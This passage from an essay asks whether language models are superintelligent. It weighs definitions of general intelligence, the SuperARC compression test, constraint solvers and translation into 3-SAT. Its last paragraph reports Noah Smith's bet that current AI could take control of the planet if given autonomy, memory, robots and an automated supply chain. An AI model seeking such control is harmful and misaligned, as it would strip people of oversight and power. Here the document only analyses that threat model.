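Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that intelligence forms a single scale on which people, language models and superintelligence could be ranked. They define intelligence as the ability to use information to achieve goals in an environment. It becomes more general as the range of goals and environments grows, but there is no neutral way to list the possible goals or decide how much each one counts.

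Suppose, for example, that an AI system outperforms every skilled adult on 40% of tasks, 60% of them on another 30%, and only 20% of them on the remaining 30%. Its overall rating depends on the rule for combining the results:

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Its best result | Outperforms everyone |
| The average | 64th percentile |
| The level it reaches on most tasks | 60th percentile |
| The level it reaches on at least 95% of tasks | 20th percentile |

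Splitting one kind of task into several would change the numbers again. The system would look better on a list with 50 kinds of puzzle and one entry for "bringing up a child" than on a list with one entry for puzzles and 50 for the different tasks in bringing up a child.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel call AI "strange intelligence" because it combines superhuman abilities with mistakes that few people would make. They conclude that neither an absurd error nor an excellent result on one kind of test shows whether a system has general intelligence. Humans fall for optical illusions that might look ridiculous to another kind of mind, but we don't treat this as evidence against human intelligence. By the same reasoning, we couldn't judge language models' general intelligence from either their failures at moving six pieces around a small board or their victory in a programming contest.

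This argument works better against a precise ranking than against the idea of superintelligence. A system that did better than the best humans at every task would rank first under any rule and any choice of weights, so nobody would need to agree on one. Chilson and Schwitzgebel could reply that such a system is unlikely as long as AI and human brains work differently, and that "virtually all domains" still requires someone to count domains. The first reply is a prediction that later systems may prove wrong, and the second matters only in borderline cases. Current models probably fall clearly short of this standard, since OpenAI's agents finish fewer than half of their two-to-four-hour research tasks without help.

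Their conclusion also applies to single tasks or a small range of them. A large and varied set of results is better evidence, and the models' successes now include mathematics, programming, medicine and languages. But constraint problems are one item on that long list, so the case for calling the models superintelligent would be almost as strong without them.

### Two alternatives to generality

Judah Goldfeder, Philippe Wyder, Yann LeCun and Ravid Shwartz-Ziv would drop generality as the goal in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026). They argue that people aren't general either. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player in history, but an ordinary computer can beat him easily, so he is good at chess only by human standards. They propose aiming for systems that can learn to exceed people at any task people can do, and can also learn useful tasks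 that people can't. They would measure progress by how quickly a system learns a new skill.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, the ability to act well in every possible environment. They consider the brain general because it could learn anything a computer can compute, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people's time and memory are always limited, and that within those limits people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

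The evidence on constraint problems partly supports their case for specialisation. A small model trained only to fit one network inside another was far more accurate at that task than GPT-5.2, and specialised programs beat commercial scheduling solvers that handle many kinds of problem. But a general-purpose model wrote those scheduling programs. A system that can quickly build a specialised program for each new problem fits their definition fairly well, and it could also reasonably be called general.

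Speed of learning is hard to measure fairly. GPT-6 Astra deciphered Napoleon's letter in six hours, but it had presumably read a great deal about ciphers beforehand, so the six hours may be a poor measure of how quickly it learns. Chollet's definition of intelligence has the same problem. Goldfeder and colleagues also do not settle which tasks count as useful, and different answers could favour different systems.

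Hector Zenil's research group proposes a test that avoids human tasks altogether. In a 2026 article in *Nature Communications*, Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues, in *SuperARC*, treat understanding as compression. Suppose a system sees the sequence 010101010101 and must write a formula or program that reproduces it. It could simply print the twelve digits, or list the positions of the 1s. Either answer is correct, but "repeat 01 six times" also captures the pattern and predicts what comes next. The score is

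score = c₁ × (share of answers that capture a pattern) + c₂ × (share that list positions) / 10 + c₃ × (share that print the digits) / 100

where only correct answers count, and each c is a number from 0 to 1 that reflects how well answers of that kind compress the sequence.

Any program that outputs the right digits is a feasible solution, in the terms of constraint problems, and the test rewards programs that are close to the shortest. GPT-4.5 reproduced every binary sequence, but always by listing positions (c₂ = 0.419), so it scored 0.042, the highest of any language model. Claude 3.5 got 80% of the sequences wrong and still scored 0.033, mostly because 6% of its answers captured a pattern.

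The test usefully shows that a correct answer can reflect very little insight, but it is limited as evidence about superintelligence. Most sequences have no short description. There are 1,048,576 binary sequences of length 20 and only 2,047 descriptions of ten bits or fewer, counting the empty one, so at most one sequence in 512 has a description half its length or shorter. For a patternless sequence, printing the digits may be the best possible answer. Zenil's group gives its own method a perfect 1.000, but that method also supplies the measure of complexity, so the score is perfect by design. The models date from 2024 and 2025. Most importantly, the researchers don't necessarily expect people to do well, and if people also score close to zero, a low score can't show that a model falls short of them.

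### Solvers were superhuman first

Solvers have beaten people at large constraint problems for decades. If handling many constraints were enough for superintelligence, these solvers would have been superintelligent long before language models, yet hardly anyone calls them even intelligent. Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who wrote in 2005 that narrow AI can often "manage and consider thousands of variables simultaneously". Chen and colleagues likewise note that a pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic but lacks general intelligence.

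Familiarity is part of the reason people don't call solvers superintelligent. The computer scientist John McCarthy reputedly joked that no one calls a system AI any more once it works. But solvers are also obviously limited, because they can do nothing until someone has turned the problem into variables and constraints.

The proof of the four-colour theorem in the 1970s shows how people and computers used to divide the work. The theorem is that four colours are enough for any flat map, with no two neighbouring regions the same colour. Mathematicians reduced the infinitely many possible maps to a large but finite number of cases, and a computer checked them. Smith uses the proof as an early example of a computer doing mental work that people could not, but the computer also depended on people for the idea of reducing the maps to cases.

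Language models can now do much of the work that people did then. They write correct formal statements for most test problems, and with Napoleon's letter, GPT-6 Astra worked out what the problem was, wrote the search program and judged the results. The comparison with solvers is therefore not a valid objection to language models in general.

A comparison with solvers suggests that language models don't owe their generality to skill at constraint satisfaction. Suppose one system can turn almost any everyday problem into a formal statement but leaves all the searching to a solver, while another searches very well but needs a formal statement to start from. The first is much more general, although it does none of the searching itself. Language models differ from solvers mostly in their grasp of language and their knowledge of the world, so a case for superintelligence should rest on those abilities.

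People also still decide what a solution should achieve. A reader of Noahpinion argued that a superintelligent system should be able to do a scientist's whole job when told to, and that only people know "what are we trying to do and why?" That may change, but for now it is a gap in what models can do on many constraint problems. For example, a solver can prove that no timetable meets everyone's requests, but the proof doesn't determine whose requests to ignore.

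### What translation into 3-SAT leaves out

Any problem whose answers can be checked quickly can be translated into 3-SAT, so a system that is good at 3-SAT may seem good at all such problems, including scheduling, packing, Sudoku and much of mathematics.

The meetings from the first section show how translation works. Let B mean that the budget meeting is at nine rather than ten, and H that the hiring meeting is at nine. The meetings can't be at the same hour, which gives two conditions: "B or H", and "not B or not H". A 3-SAT clause needs three variables, so the translation introduces a spare variable Z and replaces "B or H" with two clauses:

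B or H or Z

B or H or not Z

Z satisfies only one of the two clauses, whichever value it has, so B or H must satisfy the other. The second condition becomes two clauses in the same way. The one simple rule is now four clauses, with the same solutions as before except that Z can take either value.

Translating other problems into 3-SAT makes skill at 3-SAT universal only if the skill extends to every formula. A model that solves some formulas may still fail on the translation of a new problem, which can look nothing like them. A standard Sudoku needs 729 yes-or-no variables, one for each digit in each cell, and more than 7,000 conditions, even before they are rewritten to have three variables each. Success on random formulas with 20 variables is no reason to expect success on the Sudoku formula. Goldfeder and colleagues similarly argue that a system becomes good at planning, which is intractable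 in the worst case, by concentrating on some kinds of problem and using their structure.

If models had a general skill at constraints, their results should also hold when the same problem is written in a different form. Renaming the objects in a planning task is about the mildest such change, but GPT-5 solved about a quarter fewer tasks after it. The drop was far smaller for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so newer models may be closer to such a skill. But rewriting a Sudoku as thousands of logical clauses would be a much harder test, and it would hide the patterns that let an expert find a short argument.

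Some problems, including planning in its most general form, have no quick translation into 3-SAT at all.

The mistake behind the universality argument is common in discussions of general intelligence. Another reader of Noahpinion suggested that people wrongly treat intelligence like NP-hardness, as if solving one problem amounted to solving them all. On Daily Nous, the philosopher Kenny Easwaran objected to conflating human intelligence with Turing's idea of a universal computer. A universal machine can run any program, but it may be very slow, and someone has to supply the program. A person with enough paper and patience could carry out every step of a modern solver, but that wouldn't show how well they would plan a wedding.

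Many important tasks also can't be stated in a form that a program could check. In his later essay on Noahpinion, Smith quotes Clifford Sosin, who thinks that coding, mathematics and most administrative work suit AI because people can verify the results, while most of what matters is less orderly. Law is an example. In the discussion on Leiter Reports, the legal philosopher Brian Leiter wrote that language models decide cases more like law students than like judges. They learn from written decisions, which often leave out the judges' decisive reasons. A model could satisfy every constraint on a list for good judgments, such as citing the relevant statutes and answering each party's arguments, and still write a bad one.

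Models may still do well at tasks that require judgment. People learn judgment from examples, without a formal statement of it, and models may too. But skill at problems with checkable answers is weak evidence that they have learned it.

### Which disagreements are about words

If two people agree on how well a model does at every task but disagree about whether it is superintelligent, they disagree about what the word means. Smith and the reader who corrected his usage both think that AI is far ahead of people in some ways and behind in others, and they disagree mainly about whether to call that superintelligence.

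*AGI is Here*, a February 2026 post by a programmer, drew similar reactions. Its criteria for AGI were the abilities to reason, plan, pursue goals and attempt most human tasks. One commenter replied that AGI is a "cloud of things", so debating whether it has arrived wastes time. Another cited the philosopher Toby Ord's analogy of hikers walking up into a cloud, who may never agree on when they entered it but should rope themselves together at some point.

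The choice of word can still have consequences. The post's writer hoped the announcement would lead people to act on the risks, while some readers thought it would mainly cause anxiety. They disagreed about how people would react, which a better definition wouldn't settle.

Other parts of the dispute are factual. One is how many tasks people still do better than models, and by how much. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) finds that existing tests miss much of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people. Another factual question is whether human judgment is already close to the best possible, as Smith suspects. Long-running comparisons of people and models on decisions with known outcomes could provide evidence on this.

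Smith's most serious claim is also factual, a bet that today's AI could take control of the planet if it had permanent autonomy, long-term memory, highly capable robots and a fully automated supply chain for building more AI. He notes that humans came to dominate other animals without being better than them at everything. Whether someone accepts this bet need not depend on whether they call the systems superintelligent. Bostrom's definition is a poor test of whether a system is dangerous, because a system might be able to do great harm if it were far ahead of people in only a few domains.
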